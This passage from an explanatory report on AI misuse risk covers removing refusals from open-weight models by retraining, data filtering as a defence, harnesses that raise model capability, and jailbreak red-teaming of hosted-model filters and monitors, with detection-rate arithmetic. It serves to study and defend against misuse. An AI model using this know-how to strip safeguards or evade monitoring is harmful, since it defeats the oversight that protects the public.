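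For comparison, the team used o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", its threshold for serious concern. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also compared the biology results with those of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three Chinese open-weight models.

| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
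|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, but some differences were within the margin of error |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser; the other two not tested |
| Professional-level security puzzles | Worse | Not tested |
| Simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not tested |

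Wallace and colleagues sum this up by saying that gpt-oss fell below o3. That fairly describes OpenAI's own tests, but the two models did about equally well on SecureBio's tests. Even after retraining, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at working out what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure.

Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals, which let it use abilities it already had, and from adding a browser. The extra biology training contributed less. In cybersecurity, the retraining barely helped. The original model had never refused any of the security tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and it seldom found anything useful online.

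The team wrote that these findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". They were considering how much risk the release would add, and on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. In a version of the paper published the following year, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) described the net new harm from the release as "limited".

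The team retrained only gpt-oss and not its rivals, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the rivals could become and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. They could also have made gpt-oss look safer than it was, because they used simple software around the model and did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training data. They also warned that each release in a series could look harmless compared with the one before, while the series as a whole led to a very dangerous model.

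Any such test can also become outdated, because it measures what a skilled attacker could do with the techniques of that year, and the weights stay available after the techniques improve. By then, though, attackers will probably prefer a newer open-weight model, so it matters more whether the developers of newer models run the test too.

Few developers seem to test whether outsiders could retrain their models for harm before releasing the weights. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported doing this. Tech Against Terrorism said that summer that it knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of whether outsiders could remove the model's refusals, though this overlooks gpt-oss. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, recommends requiring tests of this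 kind before any open-weight release. It says they are harder than tests of a hosted model because the developer has to consider the whole range of models that other people might make from the weights.

### Can refusals be made to last?

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards in the weights more tamper-resistant. They usually measure success by how many training steps a safeguard withstands. Each step slightly adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. A defence that fails after ten steps hardly delays an attacker, while removing one that lasted for millions would take almost as much work as building a new model.

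Current defences against modification are fairly weak. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples, but even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The UK AI Security Institute similarly reports that attackers can undo current methods within minutes, using a few dozen examples. Defences that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

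Inventors report better results for their defences than other people do because they choose which attacks to try, and a defence may work well against those and poorly against others. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a shared set of tests. It applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, covering harmless retraining as well as deliberate attacks. Shared tests won't make the defences stronger, but they should make it harder for a developer to release a model based on a flattering result.

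Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can survive unlimited retraining, so they think the realistic aim is to make tampering expensive. But only the first person to succeed has to pay. Suppose a new defence raises the cost of removing a model's refusals from $200 to $200,000. Almost nobody would pay that, but one wealthy enthusiast or criminal group might, and could then publish the stripped copy for everyone else to download free. Such a defence therefore delays the release of a stripped copy, and the length of the delay depends on how soon someone is willing and able to pay.

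### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge, instead of training it to withhold that knowledge. This is done by filtering the training data, which means removing documents about the dangerous subject before training starts. In the formula from the previous section, refusals raise *s*, the share of attempts that safeguards stop. Filtering lowers *q*, the share of helped attempts that succeed, because the help is worse. If someone removes a filtered model's refusals, it will comply with dangerous requests but still lack the knowledge to answer them.

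O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion words and word fragments. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a small AI classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents. This two-step filter used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

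To avoid handling real weapons information, the team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team discarded questions that other models could get right from the answer options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model judged each answer separately and could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

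The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million words and word fragments of text on those subjects. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best available defences that developers add after the main training. Harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid those other defences but did not affect the filtered models. This may be the study's most useful result for a company that fine-tunes a model in good faith.

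The 10,000 steps are not directly comparable with the several hundred that other defences survive, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own defence, while the lower figure comes from outsiders trying to break somebody else's. The tenfold advantage is better evidence, because the same team attacked both kinds of defence in the same way. The study's other limits are that its models were weak and had no training as chat assistants, and that multiple-choice questions test recall of facts more than the ability to carry out a project.

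Ten thousand steps is also not many. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which an attacker could rent for around $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that data would be the real obstacle. The harmless questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and someone who wanted to restore dangerous knowledge would need experts to write or collect it. That is a serious barrier for a lone attacker, but less of one for a government. As with refusals, it would protect nobody once someone who had restored the knowledge shared the modified model.

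### What if the user supplies the missing knowledge?

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and gave the models each question with the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, largely prevented this. But when the team both retrained the models and supplied the text, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit-breaking together.

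How much this matters depends on what the user has to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little by repeating an answer from a document the user already has. A model with a search tool might add more, since it could find scattered sources, pick out the relevant ones and explain them to a beginner. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online in their own field, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would search it poorly, even with full internet access. They knew of no study that had tested this in large models. Until it is tested, filtering looks most useful for knowledge that is hard to find, and least useful where the facts are public and the difficulty lies in combining them.

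### Evidence for and against filtering

Three of the most favourable accounts of filtering are not independent of each other. O'Brien and Casper led the *Deep Ignorance* study and also wrote the survey of open problems together, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute worked on the study that the institute now recommends. Support from a separate team is therefore valuable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering out individual words and word fragments reduced medical ability as much as filtering out whole documents, with less harm to other abilities. Filtering also worked better in larger models. The largest filtered model would have needed 7,000 times as much training to become as good at medicine as an unfiltered one. This is encouraging, since the models that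 cause most concern are far larger than those in either study.

Data filtering had less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found no clear difference in biology. But a model may still learn the subject from half of the available material, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that partial filtering achieves little.

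A stronger objection to filtering training data is that it may not work for models that learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out data they considered dangerous. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may still be able to recover the missing abilities through fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, the researchers could use Evo 2's internal calculations to predict how mutations affect a virus and how harmful it is, about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data. One possible reason is that the genes of different organisms have much in common, so a model can infer much of what it was never shown. Facts in a specialist paper are harder to infer from other papers. If that is right, developers can learn little from filtering's success with chatbots about whether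 it will work for specialised biology models.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that being rude, or agreeing to a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular fact that a filter could remove. A developer who wants a model to be polite and law-abiding may even need to show it examples of rudeness and lawbreaking.

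The same team also taught their models false information about biological threats, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn. It gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores. The team thinks the false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Could filtering work for cybersecurity?

Filtering training data is much harder for cybersecurity than for biology. The biology that worries experts makes up a small share of training documents, and a model can be useful without most of it. Computer attacks, however, rely on skills that programmers use every day. Repairing a flaw in a program requires recognising it and understanding what it would let an intruder do, which is most of what an attacker needs to know. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities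 so closely tied to beneficial ones.

The gpt-oss study contains some evidence that removing knowledge about hacking cannot prevent outsiders from retraining later models to hack. When the retrained model failed at security tasks, the cause was mostly poor general competence: it used its time and tools badly, did not follow hints and abandoned promising ideas too early. More knowledge about hacking would not have fixed these faults, and a later model could overcome them without it. Every AI company is trying to make its models better at long tasks with tools, because customers pay for that.

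This evidence is indirect, since gpt-oss was trained on plenty of material about computer security and nobody has reported how a similar model would perform without that material. Removing detailed accounts of past attacks from the training data might still hinder a model, particularly with techniques that few people have written about. But the benefit would have to be large to outweigh the drawbacks. A model trained on little material about attacks would be worse at writing secure software, and the people who defend hospitals and power companies would lose a tool that well-funded attackers could get elsewhere.

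Refusals offer little protection here either, because attackers would not need to remove some models' safeguards first. The original gpt-oss attempted every security task it was given, and government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, did not stop it from trying to develop attack software.

A developer who can neither filter out a skill nor protect the refusals could still hold back part of the model. Casper and colleagues discuss running some of the model on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server, so that the developer can watch for misuse and shut off its part. However, attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and nobody knows how large it would have to be to stay secret in a leading model. The developer could also encrypt the weights so that the model works only on inputs the developer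 has prepared, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion. Both arrangements preserve some control, but people can no longer run the model without the developer's involvement, and that independence is the main attraction of open weights.

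## How does third-party software bring out abilities the developer did not see?

Outsiders can make a model more capable without changing its weights by building better software around it. They can do this with hosted models as well as open-weight ones, and it costs far less than training a model. A developer's tests may therefore understate what the model will be able to do a year after release.

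### How a harness works

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains that a harness calls the same model, unchanged, repeatedly and uses earlier answers to choose later questions. Suppose a teacher has a folder of pupils' essays on a computer and wants a list of the pupils whose essays are over 1,000 words.

1. The teacher types the goal. The harness adds a list of tools, such as "list the files in a folder" and "count the words in a file", and sends all of this to the model as text.
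2. The model answers with a line of text that asks for a list of the files.
3. The harness recognises the request and runs the ordinary command that lists files.
4. The harness adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model asks for a word count of the first essay, and the cycle repeats until the model answers that it has finished.

The model produced only text and its weights did not change, but the harness turned the text into actions. If the tools included sending e-mail and making payments, the same loop would send messages and spend money. In a plain chat window the model could not have seen the essays and would have failed completely, so a test there would have given no sign that it could do the job.

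A harness can also split a goal among several copies of the model, save notes when a task outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, or check each answer automatically and send any errors back to the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness".

The first popular program of this kind was AutoGPT, which an outside developer built around OpenAI's GPT-4. It gave the model internet access and prompted it to break a goal into smaller tasks and to rank, store and carry out those tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) notes that AutoGPT was the top trending project in April 2023 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Agents were still weak that year. In one set of tests, they could search a computer's files for a password, but none could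 set up a Bitcoin wallet. Later programs such as OpenClaw run the same kind of loop on far better models.

### How much can a harness add?

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a ten-point gain on a general knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the computing power used in training would have to grow to give the same improvement. In symbols,

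G = C′ / C

where C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is what a model without the enhancement would need to perform as well as the enhanced one.

One of their examples is LATS, a harness that tries several solutions to a problem, tests them and builds on the most promising. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than the newer GPT-4 with simple prompting. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-3.5 at about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. So

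G > (2 × 10²⁵) / (2 × 10²⁴) = 10

The gain is more than 10 because GPT-3.5 with the harness beat GPT-4 rather than only matching it. But each answer took much more computing. LATS could generate five candidates at each of eight stages and call the model twice for each candidate, for a total of 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls instead of one. That is a serious expense for a company with millions of users, but a trivial one for a person who needs a single answer.

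Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of enhancement: tools, better prompts, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the gains they could estimate were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some to more than 20 times. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training, while the cost of running the model ranged from unchanged to at least 100 times higher. Many more people could afford to enhance GPT-4 than the few organisations that could afford the roughly $50 million of computing used to train it.

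These figures are rough because the team ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering tests. Gains were also often narrow. Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, had a gain of more than 20 in mathematics but none in translation, although it had a translation tool. The measure is also meaningless for tasks like the teacher's, where harnesses matter most, because no amount of extra training would let a model read files it cannot open.

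Newer studies mostly report scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on fixing bugs in real software, where GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks in one harness and 38.8% in another. Changing the model while keeping the harness constant made a bigger difference, raising the score from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. On a test of general assistant tasks, a study cited in *Mingbird* (2026) found that the choice of harness changed a single model's score by up to 28 points.

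The evidence is mixed on whether harnesses matter more or less as models improve. Davidson and colleagues noticed that larger models often gained more from enhancements. But in *Beyond the Model* (2026), the advantage of a complex coding harness over a very simple one generally shrank with stronger models. Similarly, when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, the harness mainly affected the cost. A likely reason is that developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, which outside software once had to make them do.

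However, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a ten-model comparison in which this pattern held for repairing specific faults but reversed for open-ended work on an entire codebase. Fable 5 also gained three times as much as its predecessor from keeping notes in Anthropic's card-game test, which was another long task. Strong models may need little help with short, well-defined problems but still benefit a good deal from memory and organisation in long projects. Since a serious cyberattack or a laboratory programme would be a long project, the shrinking gains on coding tests are only slightly reassuring.

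### Why a test before release gives a lower bound

A test result sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may still succeed with a better harness, a bigger budget or more time. People who use the model after release can try every harness the testers tried, as well as any that programmers write later. The best result they can get can therefore rise from year to year while the weights stay the same.

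Limits on how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a model can use may affect test results in ways that are easy to overlook. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers estimated the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a person would need. They stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* study, the open-weight model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. The two studies used different tasks, but under a limit like the institute's, a harness that uses more tokens could make the same model look less able.

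The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds at a task once in 125 tries on average, a tester who runs it ten times has a 92% chance of seeing no successes, while someone who runs it 500 times can expect four. Those rare successes are of little use if a person has to read 500 answers to find them, but a harness that checks answers automatically makes them useful.

Test scores can also be too high. A model may have seen the answers during training, or the testers may have given it help that a real user would lack. So a score is a lower bound on the model's ability only if the test was fair, and even then it measures performance on the test, which may differ a lot from the ability to cause harm.

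People have already found ways to get more from models after their release. In *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, a researcher reported using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1 to find zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. All three models were already available, and the researcher added a new harness that kept a running record and passed work among specialised copies of the model. The developers could not have tested their models with that harness because it did not exist yet. But the report does not show how the models would have done without the harness, so its contribution is unknown.

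### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Security specialists disagreed over whether the ability came from the model or from its harness, the software built around it. Restricting access would keep the ability from attackers for a while if it came from the model, but if it came mostly from the harness, attackers could build a similar one around a model they already had.

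Anthropic's best evidence for the model's importance is a comparison between Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6. In 250 attempts each to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Carlini and colleagues also looked for new flaws with the same simple harness they had used in earlier work. It gave the model an isolated computer, a one-paragraph request and a file to focus on.

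Aisle, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, replied within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported that all eight small or cheap models he tested could recognise a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. But Fort had given each model the faulty function, a short section of the program, and explained its role. For a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, the question also hinted at the cause. Fort acknowledged that the models did not have to search for the flaws and called the results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. Most of them also reported the FreeBSD flaw in code that its maintainers had already repaired, so in real use they would have produced many false alarms.

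Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, then tested five leading public models without hints. The models did poorly when they had to search a whole file and much better when they received only the faulty function (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). Fort answered the criticism in *System Over Model* with a scanner that automatically writes notes on every file, looks for flaws and checks its own findings several times.

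| What the models received | Models | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole program, tools and a file to concentrate on | Mythos Preview | Found | Found during a thousand runs |
| The faulty function, with an explanation and sometimes a hint | Eight small or cheap models | All eight recognised it | One explained it fully, another partly |
| The whole file, without hints | Five public models, eight tries each | Main finding in 2 of 40 tries | Main finding in 1 of 40 tries, and incomplete |
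| The faulty function, without hints | The same five models | Three models recognised it every time | Mostly incomplete answers |
| The whole file, with automatic notes and checks | Six public models, three tries each | Found in 13 of 18 tries | No result reported |

Semgrep's results show that finding the right few lines is a large part of the work, and in Fort's first test, the models were given those lines. The results do not prove that the five models could never find the flaws, because Semgrep gave each model only eight tries per file. Mythos Preview produced the OpenBSD discovery and several dozen other findings in a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 altogether.

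Fort's scanner is better evidence that a harness can do the searching. It scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code and flagged hundreds of suspected flaws. People then used stronger AI assistants to examine the 30 to 40 most promising, and some were real. All the scans and comparisons cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time. An independent rerun by clearbluejar, described in *System over model tested Mythos FreeBSD local openweight*, found the FreeBSD flaw with a local open-weight model, along with 30 false alarms. An extra checking stage cut the false alarms to five and kept the real flaw. Because only the harness had changed, this is a clear, though small, example of outside software making a model more useful.

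Aisle also reported that its full commercial system had found six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had found none. This does not show that small models are enough, because the commercial system is much more elaborate than the scanner.

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's side is about building working attacks. Fort asked the models how they would exploit a flaw but did not have them build an attack, and accepted that the most inventive steps might need a model like Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no*, a review by a professional penetration tester, cites a benchmark of 41 browser flaws on which Mythos Preview achieved full control in 16 to 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two. No one in this dispute showed that a better harness could close that gap.

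Mozilla, which makes Firefox, changed both the model and the harness, which is the software around the model. Its early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how its engineers later built a harness that could test each suspected flaw by running the code. Using it with Opus 4.6, which was already public, they found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown flaws. They then put Mythos Preview into the same system, and it identified 271 flaws that they fixed in a single release. Mozilla credits both better models and better harnesses, but it did not run the two models on the same code with the same effort, so its figures cannot show how much each contributed. Mozilla was still able to use a harness it had already built when a stronger model arrived.

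### Schneier's argument, and what newer models change

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* that the harness matters as much as the model, and that people can improve a harness without huge amounts of data or large data centres. A later essay, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, adds that OpenAI almost certainly used simple harnesses when it tested how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. It also argues that open models with better harnesses can match the leading ones. Schneier therefore concludes that restricting access to particular models is futile.

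That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Schneier's main example is Aisle, which he credits with reproducing Mythos Preview's results using a smaller model and a more sophisticated harness. But Aisle's published tests with small models reproduced the easier of two showcased discoveries, and Fort describes the scanner as deliberately simple. Schneier also apparently advises Aisle, according to the penetration tester's review, which cites LinkedIn. The cost argument holds even if Aisle's results are weaker than he suggests, because a harness is ordinary software that one programmer can write and everyone else can copy.

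Schneier also observes that Fable 5 needs less of a harness and less skill from its user than earlier models did. A person can give it a difficult goal and leave it to work out the steps. SANS, a security training organisation, agrees that earlier models could do much the same with a good harness, but that the work now takes much less engineering. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete working attack by morning.

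If this trend continues, a test with a simple harness will come closer to measuring what a model can do, at least on shorter tasks. But people who could not have built a harness themselves will also be able to use more of that ability. A developer can no longer assume that only experts will get the best results from a model.

### How far can evaluators see ahead?

Outside programmers add much the same things from year to year: more tools, better memory, more attempts and better automatic checks. Developers can therefore predict the additions, but not how much each one will improve a given ability. Toolformer's gains, for example, ranged from nothing to more than twentyfold with a single set of tools.

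Evaluators can narrow the gap by testing with several of the best harnesses in use, including other people's. One is not enough, because in a study of 66 combinations cited by *Mingbird*, the ranking of models reversed from one harness to another. Evaluators can also automate the search for a better harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that started with a minimal harness and repeatedly revised it based on results, until it solved 71.9% of the tasks in a standard coding test. A developer could run a similar search on dangerous tasks before release, as outsiders could afterwards. Larger budgets also help, because a test has not found the model's limit if scores are still rising when the money runs out.

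Fort's first experiment also suggests that an evaluator could test a model twice, once on the whole problem and once with the search already done. If the model fails both tests, better search software is unlikely to make it dangerous soon. If it fails only the first, the missing piece is software that does the searching, and the developer should expect someone to write it. The second test doesn't set a firm upper limit on the model's abilities, since a later harness might help in another way, such as letting the model run code and learn from the errors.

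Because some uncertainty will remain, Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means taking precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and treated a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. The right size for a buffer depends on how long it has to last. The developer of a hosted model can watch for new kinds of use, repeat its tests as better harnesses appear, and restrict access if the results are worrying. The developer of an open-weight model can also repeat the tests, but it cannot withdraw the copies, so its buffer has to allow for every harness that people may write while the model is still worth using.

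## How well do the safeguards on hosted models hold?

The best-protected hosted models have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024, but protection is uneven. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

### The layers around a hosted model

The safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic calls the strongest it has ever applied to a model, are layered. The innermost layer is the model's training to refuse, and around it are filters for several dangerous subjects. In the filter for computer attacks, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal calculations on all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which takes the probe's result into account and decides whether to block the exchange. On most products, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers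 blocked requests instead.

Other layers deal with users and with patterns over time. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to look for misuse and study jailbreaks, and it can close accounts. It checks who people are before allowing the riskiest uses. Only vetted organisations get Mythos 5, and security professionals can use Opus 4.8 for sensitive work through a verification programme. Anthropic can also retrain its filters when someone finds a jailbreak.

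### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one particular behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class. Suppose a model should refuse twenty kinds of question about chemical weapons. Someone with a narrow jailbreak gets an answer to one and has to find a new trick for the next. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the twenty, so it is far more useful for a long project.

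Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which get past a filter without reaching anything dangerous. They are possible because the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that makes harmful requests less likely to get through.

Testers define a universal jailbreak differently. Some require it to produce detailed answers to every question on a list, while others accept a majority. The hours of work that different teams report are therefore only roughly comparable.

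### Why repeated detection matters

Suppose a monitor notices 10% of harmful exchanges, where an exchange is one request and its answer. A person who needs a single answer will get it unnoticed nine times out of ten. But if a project needs 20 exchanges, the chance that the monitor misses all of them is only about 12%. With d for the chance of noticing each exchange and n for the number of exchanges, the chance of noticing at least one is

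P = 1 − (1 − d)^n = 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Even a weak monitor can therefore be a serious obstacle to a long project, provided that someone acts on the alarm.

Harmless users set off alarms too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that a newer version of Anthropic's filters flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If that rate applies to each exchange, about one harmless user in 100 will set off an alarm within 20 exchanges. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Staff can act on fewer false alarms by waiting for several alarms from the same account, but they will then miss more harmful projects.

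| Alarms needed before staff act | Harmful projects caught within 20 exchanges | Harmless users caught within 20 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | About 1 in 100 |
| Two | 61% | About 1 in 21,000 |
| Three | 32% | About 1 in 7 million |

These figures assume that each exchange is independent, which is doubtful for both jailbreakers and harmless users. A jailbreak that hides one request from the monitor will probably hide the next. In the extreme case, the 10% is the chance that the monitor detects the jailbreak at all, so it is no more likely to catch the user after 20 exchanges than after one. Among harmless users, a microbiologist who asks about viruses all day may set off three alarms in a morning. Detection works best when the layers check for different things. For example, a trick that gets past a filter may still leave an unusual pattern in the account's history.

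An alarm also has to come early enough. The 10% monitor has a 35% chance of missing all of the first ten exchanges, and by then the user may have half of what the project needs. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tried to build attacks on flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It made 410 attempts of up to 300 turns each, and Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns. The test shows only that the filters recognise undisguised attack work.

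None of this protects an open-weight model that someone runs privately. The developer sees none of the exchanges, so d is zero, and P stays at zero however long the project lasts. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others could monitor its own customers, but anyone who objected could run the model elsewhere.

### What testers found in 2025

Anthropic ran one of the largest early tests, of filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It trained them on examples its AI had written from a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to jailbreak a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much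 computing power to be practical.

The company then built a version that needed less computing power and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. With only Claude's trained refusals in place, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4% once the filters were added. The filters increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, though in a sample of 5,000 conversations that increase could be due to chance.

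In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack its filters for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions were easier than a real attacker would face, because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find that out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could have repaired them in a product.

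The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to get past a model's safeguards. Its December 2025 report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts took 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak to the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. For the later system they had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. Both systems then complied with most of the harmful requests. The institute cautions that compliance does not show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

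Biology is among the best-defended subjects, and the same model can be weak elsewhere. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's testing team described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The institute also found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and it concludes that the developer's effort and spending matter much more. This is encouraging because companies can choose to spend more, but it also means that progress in AI will not by itself make models safer from jailbreaks.

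### What newer tests found in 2026

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published results for several later versions of Anthropic's filters. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the older design. Four worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. On an improved design, testers found two in 226,000 attempts, including one that worked on every question and took 100 hours. That difference alone could be luck, because they would have found only about four at the old rate. On a version of the improved design that uses less compute, they found five in 569,000 attempts, compared with about eleven expected at the old rate. The two results together are better evidence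 of progress, although the questions and prizes had changed by then.

Nobody in the prize programme found a jailbreak that got full answers to all eight questions from the cheaper version, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A prize competition can therefore miss jailbreaks that the best attackers would find. The final version may also have undiscovered jailbreaks, even though nobody fully jailbroke it in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

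Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report from May. The team shares the problems it finds with the companies whose models it tests.

Before Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak for its cyber abilities, and Anthropic described breaking those safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In September, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the successor, Fable 5.1. These are the strongest results so far, though they come from the company that sells the models.

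A safeguard that takes experts a few hours to break protects better against some attackers than others. A government or a criminal group could easily put in seven hours of expert work. The UK institute expects that a novice would need far longer, but a novice could wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak. The host can fix the weakness that a jailbreak exploits, and attackers then have to find another one.

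### The suspension of Fable 5

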